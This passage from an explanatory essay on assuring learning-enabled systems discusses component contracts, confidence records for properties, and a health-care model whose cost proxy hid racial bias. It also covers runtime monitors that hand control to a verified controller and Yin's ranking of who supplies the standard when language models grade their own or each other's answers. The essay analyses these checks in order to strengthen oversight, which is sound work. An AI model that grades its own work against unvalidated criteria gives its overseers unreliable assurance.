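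So the V can accommodate a probability, but the specification has to include the conditions in which it holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording these conditions in "contracts" between components. A contract for the camera would list the weather and sensor quality it assumes, and how uncertain the camera's answers may be. The carmaker would then at least know to ask both suppliers about rain. But learned components can also fail in conditions that no engineer would think to include in a contract.

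Shaw proposes replacing a simple verdict of "correct" with a record of each property of a system, including its value, how much engineers trust that value and where it came from. For the pedestrian detector, the entries would include the required 95%, the 96% measured on the test set (high confidence) and the 88% calculated for roads with more pedestrians at night (perhaps medium confidence). Somebody still has to decide whether 88% is acceptable, and Shaw describes how to choose among different kinds of evidence as an open problem.

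### Requirements that nobody wrote

Kroll and colleagues argue instead that the problem arose because developers assumed machine learning was an entirely new kind of software and widely abandoned the traditional work of finding out what a system should do.

One example is an American health care model meant to identify the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers used patients' medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because Black patients had unequal access to care, less was spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing its predictions against costs wouldn't have revealed this. The developers were concerned about bias, but didn't realise that their choice of measure concealed it. They might have found the problem before training the model if a requirements review had considered which patients could be very ill and still have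 low costs.

The paper cites work from 2014 and 2021 to support its claim that the abandonment was widespread. Regulated industries have since moved the other way. EASA's process starts with requirements, including a whole set for data, and the helicopter team wrote its requirements in detail. The criticism fits general-purpose models better, since developers often train them first and look for uses afterwards.

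Kroll and colleagues also argue that good components alone don't make a system safe, because accidents can arise from how working parts interact. That is right, and the camera and radar illustrate it. But they also write that verification and validation both evaluate whether "components behave according to spec", which is close to the 1983 IEEE definition. Under the later definitions, which cover the intended use, their evidence supports doing more validation rather than arguing against relying on it.

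### Is writing the specification the bottleneck?

AI can now write code and proofs quickly, and some engineers conclude that the slow part will be specifying what the code should do. Zheng and colleagues list "specification engineering" among the main research challenges for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models. They also point out that a proof about a network has practical value only when connected to a requirement of the whole system.

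Their remedy is to write specifications about objects instead of pixels. The detector would turn each image into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and engineers could then specify that the car must stay at least two metres from anything on the list that might be a person. A simpler, verified controller would take over whenever a monitor detected that the car was about to break such a rule. This would make much more of the system verifiable, but it wouldn't help if the detector left somebody off the list, because the rule and the monitor both depend on it.

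They would also let AI models draft the specifications, provided other tools check the drafts. One suggested check is whether a specification agrees with the system's observed behaviour. This check needs care because of the copying problem seen on Minuteman.

Shaw doubts that the writing is the hard part. She retells an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant settings such as valve positions. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst, it left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

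That requirement was short and presumably quick to write, so a faster writer, human or artificial, would not have helped. The project lacked a conversation in which an engineer and a programmer compared what they meant. If there is a bottleneck, it is the time of people who understand the reactor, who are also the people needed for validation.

### When a model writes its own criteria

Language models increasingly check one another's work, and sometimes their own. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks such checks by who supplies the standard:

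| Level | Source of the standard | An example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model itself | The model declares that its answer is correct |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the task | A program checks that the answer is a whole number |
| L2 | An independent source of truth | A measured stopping distance |
| L3 and L4 | A formal system in which a computer can settle the question | A solver finds every solution to an equation |
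| L5 | A method that settles any question at all | None can exist |

At level L0, the model verifies its answer against a standard that nobody has validated. A check by a second language model doesn't necessarily solve this. Yin counts it as L0 too, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. The usual argument for technical independence rests on the same concern.

Yin also separates checking that an answer is correct from checking that it is complete. Suppose a model has to solve x² = 9 and gives only 3. A program can put 3 into the equation and confirm that it works, but this check doesn't show that −3 is missing. Similarly, a tester can confirm every hazard on a model's list without finding the hazards it left out.

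The evidence for the scheme is modest, as Yin acknowledges. The survey behind it covers 17 papers, 11 of which Yin judged from their abstracts. In two of the four case studies, adding the checks did not make the models' answers more accurate. The rule about second models also seems too strict. Two models with different training may share only some of their mistakes, so the second could still catch some of the first one's errors. Developers can measure how many it catches by planting known mistakes.

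A company that sets a 95% target for its own detector is in much the same position as a model that writes the criteria for its own work. The usual remedy is to have outsiders review the target. They could also review criteria written by AI, which are often short enough to read even when the work they apply to is too long.

The ranking also doesn't show whether a standard is right. A formal proof that the car brakes at 29 metres would be near the top of Yin's table, but a driver's report that the car slid into a barrier in the rain would give the engineers a better reason to change the 8 m/s² figure.
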